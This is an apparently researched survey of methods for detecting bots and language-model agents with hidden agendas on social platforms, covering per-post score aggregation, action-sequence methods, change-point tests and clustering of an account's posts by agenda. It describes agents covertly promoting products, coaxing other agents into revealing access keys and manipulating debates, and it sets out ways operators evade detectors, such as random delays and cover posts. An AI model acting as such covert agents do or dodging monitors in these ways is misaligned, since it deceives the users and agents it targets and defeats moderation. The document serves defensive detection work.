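Trokhymovych and colleagues scored the messages in Fox8-23, the real dataset built from the fox8 botnet, and then averaged each account's scores. The table gives the AUC before and after averaging, which gives an idea of how much aggregation helps in practice. The three classifiers at the top are their own, each fine-tuned from a different language model.

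| Detector | AUC, single messages | AUC, accounts |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, own training data | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| RoBERTa, own training data | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3, own training data | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| Hand-made linguistic features, own training data | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| OSM-Det | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| GECScore | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| Binoculars | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.543 | 0.672 |

Every detector improved, including two that did little better than guessing on single messages. In a test of how many messages the method needs, the mBERT version already reached about 0.97 with 20 randomly sampled messages per account.

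These numbers allow a rough estimate of the dependence between messages. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, a detector with an AUC of 0.72 on one message would reach about 0.995 with 20. The measured AUC with 20 messages is 0.97, equivalent to about ten independent messages. Averaging an account's whole history gives 0.989, equivalent to about 15, though Fox8-23 contains around 160 tweets per account. Averaging 20 messages therefore gives most of the benefit, as the formula for correlated posts predicts.

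The three trained classifiers also show that the best detector on single posts may not be the best on whole accounts. Gemma 3 was marginally the best of the three on messages but clearly the worst on accounts. By the same rough conversion, averaging Gemma 3's scores helped only as much as having about seven independent messages would. A likely reason is that its mistakes cluster on particular accounts, where averaging cannot cancel them.

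The low scores on single messages may partly come from the labels. Fox8-23 labels accounts, so a message counts as machine-written if it came from the botnet, whether or not a model wrote it. A detector that correctly classifies a human-written message in a bot's history would be marked wrong.

Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that the botnet dates from before language models wrote as well as they do now. In their synthetic data, messages were harder to detect when they came from the larger of two models, or when the model had seen similar past threads by the user it was imitating. In the second case, the AUC of their RoBERTa classifier fell from 0.986 to 0.953. An AUC of 0.97 with 20 messages is therefore probably near the best result to expect against a careful operator today.

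### How many posts detection needs

As language models write more like humans, it becomes harder to tell from a single post whether a model wrote it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) examines whether more samples can make up for this. It measures the difference between human and machine text by the total variation distance, δ, which is the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate that any detector could achieve on one sample. If a detector flags 30% of agents' posts and 10% of ordinary posts, δ is at least 0.2.

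They prove that as long as δ is above zero, enough independent samples make detection as accurate as one likes. To reach an AUC of A, it is enough to have a number of samples of the order of

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − A))

The square arises because evidence and noise accumulate at different rates. Over n posts, the expected difference in flags between an agent and an ordinary user grows in proportion to nδ, while random variation grows only as √n. The ratio of the two is about δ√n, so halving δ quadruples the number of posts needed. A model that reduced δ from 0.2 to 0.02 would raise the requirement from 50 posts to 5,000. Higher accuracy raises it much less, since going from an AUC of 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles the logarithm.

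The theorem is much more reassuring for a platform with years of data than for a moderator judging a suspicious newcomer. It shows that a good enough detector exists, but not how to build one. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the analysis to dependent samples, which increase the number needed. A quirk that affects a person's entire history is a bigger problem, because adding more posts doesn't average it out.

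The simple version of the theorem also assumes that all the samples come from the same source, but many agents with an agenda pursue it in only a few of their posts. If 5% of an agent's posts serve the agenda and the rest match everybody else's, the average δ per post falls by a factor of 20 and the bound grows by a factor of 400. This bound is for the worst case, though. Posts that serve an agenda can be quite distinctive, and a good way of combining scores uses this.

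### Choosing a rule for a rare agenda

Suppose an agent recommends a brand of boot in 10 of its 200 posts, or 5%, and otherwise chats about routes and weather. A promotion classifier gives the ordinary posts an average score of 0.10 and the recommendations an average of 0.80.

The mean is the obvious rule, and it suits a property present in most of an account's posts, such as machine authorship in a botnet. In this example, the agent's few promotional posts barely raise it. The agent's mean is 0.135, and an honest member who likes discussing equipment could average 0.14 without recommending anything. A mean promotion score would have had the same problem with the fox8 botnet, where about 3% of an average account's tweets linked to the promoted sites.

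The maximum, by contrast, can catch the agent from a single recommendation, but it can also flag an innocent account because of one misjudged post. Suppose 1% of ordinary posts score above a strict cut-off. Someone with ten posts has a 10% chance of at least one such score, and someone with 200 posts has an 87% chance, so the rule penalises people for posting a lot. It makes sense only for signs that innocent accounts almost never produce, such as a referral code that belongs to a known campaign.

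Counting the share of posts that score above a strict cut-off works much better. If 60% of the agent's recommendations and 1% of all other posts pass the cut-off, the agent will have about eight high scores in 200 posts, and an ordinary member will have about two. Flagging accounts with at least six high scores (3% of their posts) gives a recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 1.6%. These figures again assume that posts are independent, so the real false-positive rate would be higher.

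The cut-off has to be strict. A looser one might catch 90% of the recommendations and 10% of other posts. The agent would then average 28 high scores and an ordinary member 20, but ordinary members' counts would vary by about four either way. With the strict cut-off, the gap between the averages shrinks from eight to about six, but ordinary members' counts vary by only 1.4.

The log-likelihood sum leads to nearly the same rule if the investigator adjusts the ratios for how rarely an agent's posts promote its agenda. A high score then multiplies the odds that the account is an agent by almost 4, and a post without one multiplies them by 0.97. Innocent posts hardly count in the account's favour, as they should, because an agent with a rare agenda writes mostly innocent posts. If the investigator used the ratios from the 30% detector instead, each innocent post would cut the odds by 22%, and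 an agent could avoid detection by writing enough posts on unrelated topics.

Another approach is to join an account's posts into one long text and score that. This mainly helps when the posts are short, because authorship detectors perform worse on short texts. For example, the RoBERTa classifier of Trokhymovych and colleagues had an AUC of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those above 150.

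Yang and Menczer joined each fox8 account's tweets because single tweets were short, then moved on to methods that score each tweet separately. Joining has the same weakness as the mean when an agenda is rare, since the ten recommendations make up about 5% of the text. The investigator also can't tell which posts produced the score, and so has no specific posts to show a moderator.

A model trained on labelled accounts can combine several of these summaries and learn how much weight to give each. *TRACE-Bot* runs Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR on all of a user's tweets. For each detector, it computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of the scores, and the share above a cut-off. It feeds these numbers into a neural network, along with the account's profile and the sequence of its posts, replies and retweets.

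When an account pushes its agenda in only a few posts, the standard deviation of its scores and the share above the cut-off should be the useful features, because a few high scores among many low ones raise both. But the model can only learn this from labelled accounts that behave this way, and the public datasets contain few of them.

The tests in *TRACE-Bot* give little support to the tweet scores. Alone, the scores achieved an F1 of 0.835 on Fox8-23 and 0.795 on BotSim-24, the simulated dataset. Removing them from the full model lowered its F1 from 0.985 to 0.980 on Fox8-23 and raised it from 0.976 to 0.985 on BotSim-24. Profile information alone matched the full model on Fox8-23 and beat it on BotSim-24, with 0.990. The model's high overall accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that the tweet scores work. Per-post scores may still be useful, since profile details tend to contain artifacts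 of data collection that could explain their strong results.

When an agenda appears in 5% of posts, the best way to combine the scores is usually to take the share of posts scoring above a strict cut-off, or to sum log-likelihood ratios suited to a rare signal. Both methods require an investigator to have some idea what the agenda is, because someone has to build the promotion or stance score first.

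### Combining scores by time and topic

If an operator spreads a campaign over hundreds of accounts with short histories, an investigator can combine the per-post scores across accounts, such as for all messages on one topic in one hour. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Lost in Transformation* with classifiers that were unreliable on single messages. The researchers could still find campaigns if the campaigns released a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

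A campaign is much easier to detect when its messages arrive close together. Suppose a topic receives 1,000 ordinary messages an hour and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them, so an hour normally brings 20 flags, give or take four or five. A campaign adds 50 messages, of which the classifier catches 30. If they all arrive within an hour, the count jumps from 20 to 50, which would almost never happen by chance. If the operator spreads them over a week, they add 30 flags to a weekly total of about 3,400, which normally varies by almost 60.

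Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, extends the idea to groupings by user, time and topic. He placed GPT-written messages in streams of real ones and compared several detectors of single messages. A RoBERTa-based detector performed best. On the synthetic campaigns, combining its scores revealed clear patterns of what he calls micro-campaigns.

He then applied the method to social media data from the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content, along with activity that appeared coordinated across users, time windows and emerging topics. The synthetic test is the stronger evidence because Grimme had planted the artificial messages and could check whether the method found them. Calculating a false-positive rate for the election data would require confirming who wrote the messages without relying on the detector.

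The election findings also have an innocent explanation. More people used language models to write during 2024, and a televised debate brings thousands of them to the same topic within minutes. Flagged messages would cluster by time and topic even without a coordinated campaign. To rule this out, an investigator would need to compare the number of flags with the number expected when independent people react to the same news.

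### Machine writing is not a hidden agenda

The main objection to this line of work is that it detects machine writing, which many honest people also post. Sun and colleagues applied the detector OSM-Det to about 2.4 million posts. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it attributed to AI rose from 1.8% to 37% on the blogging site Medium and from 2.1% to 39% on the question-and-answer site Quora. On Reddit, the share rose only from 1.3% to 2.5% by July 2024. The detector wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of human texts from these platforms, so such errors could account for much of the Reddit figure but not the Medium or Quora figures.

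The true shares are uncertain because the detector transfers poorly to some kinds of text, and they have probably risen since 2024. Covert campaigns are very unlikely to account for more than a third of Medium's posts. Sun and colleagues also trained OSM-Det to count human text polished by a model as AI-written. This definition is reasonable for measuring the spread of AI writing, but it puts a member who has a model correct her English in the same category as an account with no human writer.

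Combining scores makes this problem worse. In the 50-post example, a member who passes every comment through a language model would collect about 15 flags, the same as an agent, and the rule would flag her 96% of the time. If one in ten ordinary members did this, the false-positive rate would rise from 2.5% to about 12%. A longer history would strengthen the correct conclusion that a model produced her sentences, but it would not help a moderator distinguish her from a covert advertiser.

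The hiker paid by a boot manufacturer to praise its boots would pass the same test, because she writes her own posts. On Moltbook, nearly every account is supposed to be an agent, so an authorship score cannot separate honest accounts from deceptive ones.

The same arithmetic would work with promotion or stance scores, but the evidence for it comes from detecting authorship. The account-level results on Fox8-23 and those in *TRACE-Bot* concern whether an account is a human or a bot, not whether a detector can find a concealed aim. Promotion and stance scores would also miss some agendas. The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview had nothing to sell and argued against whatever each poster believed, so a moderator who scored their comments for product promotion or for one political position would have found very little.

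## Finding patterns in the order and timing of an account's actions

A sum of scores doesn't depend on the order of the posts. Suppose Anna and Ben each write the same 240 posts on the hiking forum over twelve weeks, and 12 of the posts recommend a brand of boot. Anna makes one recommendation a week, usually because somebody has asked. Ben makes none for eight weeks and then three a week, mostly unprompted. Their average promotion scores, shares of high scores and sums of log-likelihood ratios are identical, but only Ben's history looks like an account that built up trust and then used it to promote a product.

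To detect the difference, a method has to treat the history as a sequence, tracking which action follows which, how long the account pauses and how it reacts to other people. Many such methods ignore the wording of the posts, which is useful now that a language model can easily vary it.

### Botometer

The best-known detectors of the past decade largely ignored the sequence of an account's actions. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) describes the detector that became Botometer, which uses features of an account's profile, language, social network and activity. It summarizes timing with statistics such as the average gap between posts, which lose most of the information about order.

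Botometer still does well on familiar bots. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.92 for its fourth version on 14 collections of Twitter accounts, though Botometer's developers had trained it on the same collections. Botometer missed almost all of the fox8 botnet. It also needs live Twitter data, so Katyal could not run it on his archived accounts. Researchers still use its features; for example, *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) feeds them to neural networks.

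### Digital DNA

In Rome's 2014 mayoral election, a marketing firm working for one candidate ran almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. The accounts used stolen photos and invented biographies, had thousands of followers, and mostly tweeted quotations. But whenever the candidate posted a tweet, they all retweeted it within minutes. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues developed a method called digital DNA to find groups like this (*Social Fingerprinting*, 2017).

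The method writes each of an account's actions as a letter, with A for a tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. It then looks for the longest unbroken string of letters that several accounts share. Here is an invented example with three short histories:

| Account | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A A **C T T A T** C |
| 2 | **C T T A T** A A C |
| 3 | T T T C A A C A |

Each account has three tweets, two replies and three retweets, so counting actions cannot tell them apart. Accounts 1 and 2 share the five-action string CTTAT. The longest string all three accounts share is AAC, which is three actions long.

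For larger groups, the researchers compute the longest string shared by at least two accounts, then by at least three, and so on. This length never increases as the number of accounts rises. It falls quickly among independent people, but among bots that follow one script it stays high until the number of accounts exceeds the number of bots, then drops steeply. Cutting the group at the steepest drop separates the suspected bots from the other accounts without any labelled examples.

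Cresci and colleagues tested this method on 991 of the Rome accounts and on 464 accounts that advertised Amazon products, mixing each group with about as many human accounts. The method found 97% of the Rome bots with a precision of 98%. It found 86% of the Amazon bots and flagged no humans. An older detector that judged accounts one at a time found 17% of the Rome bots and 41% of the Amazon bots.

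Those results overstate the method's strengths in some ways. About half the accounts in each test were bots, and performance fell in a further test where bots made up between 1% and 10% of the accounts. The human accounts belonged to people who had answered the researchers' questions on Twitter. They probably reply to strangers more than most users do, which would make them easier to tell from bots that mainly retweet. A rival method that used only seven features and ignored the order of actions reached an F1 of 0.94 on the Rome accounts, compared with 0.98 for digital DNA, and both methods scored 0.92 on the Amazon accounts.

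The researchers also tested whether operators could evade detection by reordering their bots' actions. They shuffled every bot's history 1,000 times. The shared strings became shorter but remained much longer than those among humans, because each bot mostly repeated one kind of action. By a rough calculation, two random strings of 3,200 letters will share a run of about 15 by chance if the three letters are equally common. If one letter makes up 80% of each string and the other two 10% each, the expected run is about 39. Two honest fans who mostly retweet could therefore share a long string without knowing of each other. A null model for digital DNA has to keep each account's mix of actions and randomise only their order.

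Detection also depends on what the letters represent. In *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016), an earlier paper on the method, strings that recorded the type of action distinguished the Amazon bots from people almost perfectly, but strings that recorded what the tweets contained, such as links or hashtags, showed no significant difference between the two groups.

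### BLOC

Digital DNA has no letter for time, so ten retweets produce the same string whether they took ten seconds or ten weeks. Nwala, Flammini and Menczer (2023), in *A language framework for modeling social media account behavior*, added symbols for pauses in a system called BLOC (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization).

BLOC writes an account's actions as a string of symbols, including T for posting, p for replying to a stranger, π for replying to oneself and R for resharing a friend's post. A dot marks any pause longer than a chosen limit, such as a minute. In the paper's example, Alice posts a message, waits two and a half minutes, replies to a stranger, replies to herself 50 seconds later and reshares a friend's post three days later. Her string is T.pπ.R. A finer version uses different symbols for pauses of minutes, hours, days and longer. A second string records the contents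 of each post, with letters for text, links, hashtags, images and mentions.

The next step splits the strings into words. One way is to cut at the pauses, which turns Alice's actions into the words T, pπ and R. Another is to take every pair of neighbouring symbols. Long repetitions are shortened, so that four retweets in a burst and six retweets in a burst become the same word. The system then describes each account by how often it uses each word, weighted by how rare the word is:

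weight = f × (1 + log(D/d))

where f is the number of times the account uses the word, D is the number of accounts and d is the number of accounts that use the word at all. With natural logarithms and 1,000 accounts, each use of a word that everybody uses counts as 1, and each use of a word that only ten accounts use counts as 5.6. A classifier can compare accounts by these weights even when they share no long string.

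Nwala and colleagues illustrate the idea with three accounts. A person's words averaged 1.35 symbols, because people tend to do one thing and stop, while a bot's averaged 4.0. The third account, which the researchers had set up to post threads of news updates, averaged 3.88. Long words are therefore a sign of automation at most, since a harmless news feed also produces them. The researchers report that their method performed comparably to or better than the leading methods in full tests for finding both bots and coordinated accounts, while using far fewer features.

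BLOC keeps the order of actions inside a word but not the order of the words. If Ben had made his unprompted recommendations in the first four weeks instead of the last four, his BLOC weights could be the same.

### Accounts that ignore feedback

People are more likely to post again after a warm response, but someone paid to fill a quota has less reason to care how a post is received. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) used this difference to look for accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 American election. The accounts were operated by people rather than bots, so the study is a useful test of methods that do not depend on automation.

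The US Congress had published a list of 2,752 such accounts, and the researchers had tweets from 1,148 of them. They kept only accounts that had posted at least ten times and had been reshared, answered or mentioned in at least ten posts by others. That left 342 trolls, whom they compared with 1,981 other users who had tweeted about the election.

A first attempt to group accounts by their actions alone did little to separate the trolls from other users. Trolls made up about 15% of all accounts and between 14% and 17% of four of the five resulting groups. In the fifth group, whose members replied a lot, they made up 5%.

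The researchers then added what happened just before each action. At any step, somebody has just reshared the account's post, somebody has replied to or mentioned it, or nobody has responded. The account then posts, reshares, replies or stays silent. This gives 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, and each account's history is recorded as a sequence of them.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn it the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and estimates the rewards that would explain them. In its most common form, the probability of a whole chain of situations and actions is taken to grow with the total reward along it:

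P(chain) ∝ exp(Σ r(situation, action))

The method finds values of r that make the account's real history likely. If a member posts mainly after others have reshared her posts, "reshared, then posts" gets a high estimated reward. An account that posts just as much when no one has responded gets similar rewards for posting in every situation. The researchers gave each account's estimated rewards to a classifier, which reached an AUC of 0.891. They concluded that the trolls kept posting regardless of feedback from ordinary users and concentrated on spreading their own content.

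This comes closer to detecting an agenda than digital DNA or BLOC does, because it concerns an account's apparent goals. But plenty of honest accounts ignore feedback, including those of weather services and people who post their daily runs. The filter also removed about 70% of the trolls for whom tweets were available, so the result applies only to accounts that other people respond to.

### Change within one account's history

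A detector can also compare an account with its own past. Ariyarathne and colleagues cut each account's BLOC string into segments, for example at every pause longer than an hour. They measured how much each segment differed from the one before it, or from everything before it. They counted how many of an account's differences were small, medium or large, and gave these counts to a classifier.

One of their two measures of difference ignores order within a segment and compares only how often each word occurs. The other keeps the order by using a file compressor:

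distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is the size of a segment after compression, and xy is the two segments joined. If y repeats the patterns in x, xy takes up little more space after compression than one segment alone, so the distance is close to 0.

Human accounts mostly changed by moderate amounts. Some bots hardly changed, and others changed drastically, possibly because someone had repurposed them. The table compares the F1 scores of the best version of the method and the best alternative the researchers tried.

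| Accounts | Behaviour change | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 14 collections of bots and humans | 0.86 | 0.92 (Botometer) |
| fox8 botnet | 0.94 | 0.99 (shared retweets or synchronised activity) |
| 32 state-run campaigns, average | 0.88 | 0.76 (synchronised activity) |

The team chose the best settings using the same accounts it reports results for, so its own scores are probably a little high. The campaign results also come from a classifier trained on labelled accounts from the same campaign, which investigators of a new campaign would not have.

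These tests give some direct evidence on whether order helps. When segments were cut in the same way, the compression measure averaged 0.88 on the campaigns, compared with 0.79 for the order-blind measure. On fox8, the order-blind measure did slightly better, scoring 0.94 to the compression measure's 0.93.

### Finding the date of a change

The features in that study describe how much an account tends to change, but a moderator who suspects Ben also wants to know when he changed. Statisticians call this change-point detection. Suppose a promotion classifier gives Ben's posts these weekly averages:

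| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

For every possible split after week k, the test compares the average before the split with the average after it:

t(k) = |mean after − mean before| / (s × √(1/k + 1/(n − k)))

where n is the number of weeks and s is the typical distance of a week's score from the average on its own side of the split. The division matters because a gap of 0.10 means little if the scores jump around by that much every week, or if one side contains only a week or two.

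For a split after week 8, the averages are 0.10 and 0.20 and s is 0.035, which gives t = 4.7. Splitting after week 7 gives t = 2.2, and after week 9, t = 3.9. The split after week 8 has the largest t, so that is the estimated date of the change.

Because the test picks the best of eleven splits, the standard significance tables for t do not apply. A simple alternative is to shuffle the weeks many times and count how often t reaches 4.7 or more. With these scores, that happens only when the four highest weeks all come first or all come last, which is true of 2 in every 495 orderings, or 0.4%. This is strong evidence about a single account that a moderator already suspected. But at that rate, a search through 10,000 accounts would produce about 40 false alarms, and probably more, because an account's scores in neighbouring weeks are not independent.

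To catch the change as it happens, a moderator can keep a running total instead. Each week, the total goes up by the amount the score exceeds 0.15, or down by the amount it falls short, but never below zero. Ben's total stays at zero for eight weeks, then rises to 0.02, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.20. An alarm set at a total of 0.15 goes off in week 12. A lower setting would flag him sooner but also flag more innocent members.

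Many innocent events produce the same shift:

- Spring arrives, and half the forum is buying boots.
- A manufacturer launches a new model, or the moderators start a weekly thread about equipment.
- A member takes up a new hobby, changes jobs or finally finds boots that fit.
- The investigator updates the classifier, which then scores later posts differently from earlier ones.
- Somebody steals the account. The promotion is real in this case, but its original owner is innocent.
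- An openly declared AI agent drifts away from its instructions.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examines Chirper.ai, a social network where every user is a language-model agent. Each agent normally starts with a written personality, but its posts became less similar to that text over time. An agent can therefore change its subject without new instructions from its operator.

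Subtracting the forum's average score for each week removes the effects of seasons and product launches, since these affect everybody. To check for the other causes, somebody has to read the posts before and after the date of the change. An operator can also avoid causing a change in the scores. If Ben had recommended the boots once a week from the start, as Anna did, his scores would have stayed steady. But he would have had less time to earn trust first, and his promotional posts would have added up from the first week.

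### Which signals language-model agents are likely to keep

In a single-author preprint from June 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, Katyal tried to measure which features still identify a bot after its operator rewrites its posts. He removed surplus links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters from the bots' tweets until they resembled human ones. The AUC of a classifier based on content fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while that of his classifier based on account details stayed at 0.981. In a harsher test, he replaced the content measurements with values typical of humans, and the content classifier's AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than chance.

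The account features were bound to stay stable, because none of them uses the text of a post. The experiment did not use a language model to rewrite text, and the accounts date from 2017 and 2018. The content classifier was a weak baseline, since it only measured things like length and the number of links in a biography and a single tweet. The experiment shows that such counts are fragile, but it does not test modern AI-text detectors or any method based on sequences. Katyal points out that bought accounts and patiently built ones defeat features like age. He suggests looking for a break in behaviour, such as six years of hobby posts followed by six weeks of political messaging, but did not test this.

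On Chirper, by contrast, agents' posts seemed to become easier to identify as AI-written. Hashemi and Macy collected 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024 and ran a commercial detector on a daily sample. The detector's average estimate of how likely the posts were to be AI-written rose over time. Hashemi and Macy suggest that agents reinforce one another's style, but did not test this. The platform might also have changed its models, or the detector might be better at recognizing newer ones. The sample size is unclear because the paper gives both 100 posts a day and a total of 383,000, but 100 a day would total only about 40,000 over the period.

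Even if the agents' influence on one another is the cause, the same effect may not occur on a forum where most users are people, because an agent there reads mostly human posts and might drift toward human style instead. An investigator could check by running the same detector on an account's early and late posts and comparing the results.

Timing is probably the easiest signal in this section to fake. The Zurich team on r/changemyview added a random delay before each comment, and a program could as easily copy the pauses from a real person's history. The check is still worth running because some operators do not disguise their timing. One Moltbook account, for example, had a median gap of 2.2 seconds.

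Long identical strings of actions come from a shared script. Agents on Chirper have no such script, because each one repeatedly chooses its next action from a menu. A thousand agents with the same model and similar instructions might still produce a similar mix of posts and replies, and that mix was the part of the digital DNA signal that remained after shuffling. This is a guess, because the published scores for digital DNA come from scripted bots of the mid-2010s.

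Indifference to feedback seems to be a less durable signal. The Rome bots never answered the people who tried to talk to them, but a language model can hold a conversation with everyone who replies. Swarms, as Schroeder and colleagues define them, also adjust to engagement in real time. Such agents might respond too reliably. The method of Luceri and colleagues could in principle learn to recognise this, but only from labelled examples of agents that behave this way.

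An operator who wants an account to gain trust first and promote an agenda later has to change its behaviour at some point, so this signal is harder to avoid. Change within an account's history is therefore the most promising of these signals for detecting language-model agents, though the evidence is thin. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested only one botnet that ran on a language model, fox8, from 2023. The human accounts they compared it with come from older collections, and people whose tweets date from different years can hardly retweet the same new posts or be active at the same time. That may explain much of the alternatives' score of 0.99.

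A proper test would need agents from 2025 or 2026 whose operators recorded the day each one began pursuing its agenda. It would also need ordinary members who changed jobs, took up hobbies or shopped for boots during the same weeks.

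## Sorting one account's history into separate agendas

An investigator can date a change in an account's behaviour only if the account replaces one kind of post with another. But an agent can also pursue several aims at once. Suppose an agent in a submolt about coding writes 24 posts in a month. Fourteen are ordinary talk about code, six promote a cryptocurrency wallet, and four coax other agents into revealing configuration secrets, such as their software's access keys. If the three kinds alternate all month, there is no change to date, and an average score over the 24 posts describes none of the three kinds well.

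To see what the account is doing, the investigator has to sort its posts into behavioural clusters, groups of posts that appear to serve the same agenda. Clusters are also more useful to a moderator than one score for the whole account. For example, a moderator who has the four posts seeking secrets can see who answered them and warn those agents' operators to change their keys.

### A two-stage procedure from Moltbook

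In an appendix to *Moltbook Moderation*, Al-Lawati, Tripto and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for sorting an account's history into separate agendas. They assume that an agent with a hidden agenda will reveal it through its pattern of posts, because the same system prompt (its operator's standing instructions) shapes all of them.

In the first stage, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judges one post or comment at a time:

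f₁(cᵢ, ctxᵢ) → (yᵢ, tᵢ, eᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the post and ctxᵢ is its context, such as the thread it replies to and the submolt's description. The model returns a label yᵢ (benign or malicious), a set of intent types tᵢ and a short explanation eᵢ.

In the second stage, the model reads everything the account has posted in one submolt, in order of time, together with the judgements from the first stage:

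f₂(H, ctx) → {(k, yₖ, tₖ, Pₖ, p̂ₖ)} for k = 1, …, K

H is the annotated history and ctx describes what is normal in the submolt. K is the number of clusters, which the model chooses but which must be at least one. Each cluster k has its own benign or malicious label yₖ, its intent types tₖ, the posts that belong to it, Pₖ, and a guess p̂ₖ, two or three sentences long, at the system prompt behind them. For the 24 posts, an ideal answer would look like this:

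| Cluster | Label | Intent type | Posts | Guessed system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | Inform | 14 | Help other agents with their code. |
| 2 | Malicious | Persuade | 6 | Bring readers to the wallet without sounding like an advertisement. |
| 3 | Malicious | Deceive | 4 | Get other agents to show how they store their keys, and make it seem routine. |

The researchers also tell the model to treat a harmless warm-up followed by a new agenda as a strong sign of malice, and a post without a moderation note as a weak sign of innocence. They tell it to call a cluster malicious only when the pattern clearly points to deliberate manipulation.

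The prompts printed in the paper would not produce everything in the two functions. With the first-stage prompt, the model only judges whether a moderator should approve the post and explains why. The second-stage prompt includes each post's title, note and labels but not its text. The model then returns a label, intent types and an explanation for each cluster, but not a list of posts or a guessed system prompt. Anyone who copied these prompts would get descriptions of agendas without knowing which posts they were based on. An investigator should add the missing fields and include each post's full text.

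Al-Lawati and colleagues used the procedure to draw up the list of five intents for a different system, which questions agents directly. They did not build the procedure as a detector, and they leave the use of an account's history in their detector to future work. People checked a sample of the model's annotations from both stages, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with the annotations or give an accuracy figure for the clusters.

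The procedure is a sensible design, but nobody has shown how often it finds the right clusters. The test data couldn't provide that figure because each of its 473 synthetic agents has a single intent, so no history contains two agendas to separate.

### Scoring a grouping of the 24 posts

Testing how well a method sorts posts requires histories with known agendas and a way to compare the method's groups with the true ones. The measures usually used for this comparison can hide the most important mistake.

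Suppose a program groups the 24 posts by subject. The six wallet posts form one group. The four secret-seeking posts are about deployment and environment variables, so the program puts them with the 14 coding posts, and the most harmful agenda doesn't get its own group.

The Rand index is the share of pairs of posts on which two groupings agree, either by putting the two posts together or by keeping them apart. Twenty-four posts form 276 pairs. The program is wrong only on the 14 × 4 = 56 pairs that join a secret-seeking post to an ordinary one, so its Rand index is 220/276, or about 0.80.

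Some of that agreement would arise by chance. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

ARI = (T − E) / (M − E)

T is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings. E is the expected value of T if the groups had the same sizes but random members, and M is the average number of pairs that each grouping puts together. An index of 1 means the groupings match perfectly, and 0 means they match only as well as expected by chance. The true grouping puts 91 + 15 + 6 = 112 pairs together, and the program puts together those 112 plus the 56 wrong ones, for a total of 168. So T is 112, E is 112 × 168/276 = 68.2, and M is 140. The index is (T − E)/(M − E) = 43.8/71.8, or 0.61.

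A score of 0.61 may suggest that something is wrong, but the index doesn't measure how serious the mistake is. Another program might find all four secret-seeking posts but needlessly split the coding posts into two groups of seven.

| Groups returned | Rand index | Adjusted Rand index | Secret-seeking posts in their own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 6 | 0.80 | 0.61 | No |
| 7, 7, 6 and 4 | 0.82 | 0.60 | Yes |
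| All 24 together | 0.41 | 0.00 | No |

The program that loses the harmful agenda scores slightly higher on the adjusted Rand index than the one that finds it. Extra cover posts make this problem worse. If the account had written 190 posts of coding talk instead of 14, merging the four secret-seeking posts with them would give a Rand index of 0.96 and an adjusted index of 0.73, because most pairs would be two cover posts. Histories this lopsided are realistic, since the fox8 accounts rarely linked to the sites they promoted.

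Scoring each agenda separately is better. For each true agenda, the researcher finds the best-matching group and calculates recall, precision and F1. The best match for the secret-seeking agenda is the group of 18, which contains all four of that agenda's posts. Recall is therefore 100%, but precision is only 4/18, or 22%, and F1 is 0.36. The wallet agenda has an F1 of 1 and the coding talk 0.88. A researcher who reports the lowest of the three F1 scores, or at least the score for every malicious agenda, can't overlook the failure.

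Separate scores also work when one post serves two aims. "I moved my deployment keys into this wallet's vault. Where do you keep yours?" is both an advertisement and an attempt to get secrets. The Rand index in its usual form requires every post to be in exactly one group, so a researcher would have to assign this post to one agenda and count the other as an error. Annotators who judge each agenda separately can mark the post as serving both. The notation of f₂ also allows a post to appear in two clusters.

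### Why text similarity finds subjects

The program in the example groups posts by subject because of how it measures similarity. Programs that cluster text usually start by turning each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Much of that similarity comes from subject matter. An honest question about how to keep access keys out of shared code uses nearly the same words as a dishonest one that invites people to paste their settings. The dishonest author's aim may show in only half a sentence.

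The wallet posts are easy to find in a coding submolt because they are off topic. But an agent promoting a wallet in a cryptocurrency submolt would be as hard to detect as the one that collects secrets. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that content filters also miss posts that seem harmless but serve a hostile aim. In their example of an attempt to extract secrets, a post in a coding submolt prompts agents to share details of their deployment pipelines, including environment variables.

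Similarity also misleads an investigator who doesn't know how many agendas to look for. A common remedy is to try two groups, then three, then four, and keep the number with the best silhouette score. For each post, this score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other posts in its own group and b is its average distance from the posts in the nearest other group. Suppose the secret-seeking posts are 0.25 apart from one another, 0.30 from the coding talk and 0.70 from the wallet posts. If they share a group with the coding talk, each scores about 0.58. If they have their own group, as they should, each scores only 0.17. The ordinary coding posts would have a nearby rival group as well, so their scores would also fall. The method would choose two groups, and the investigator would have a number that seemed to confirm the choice.

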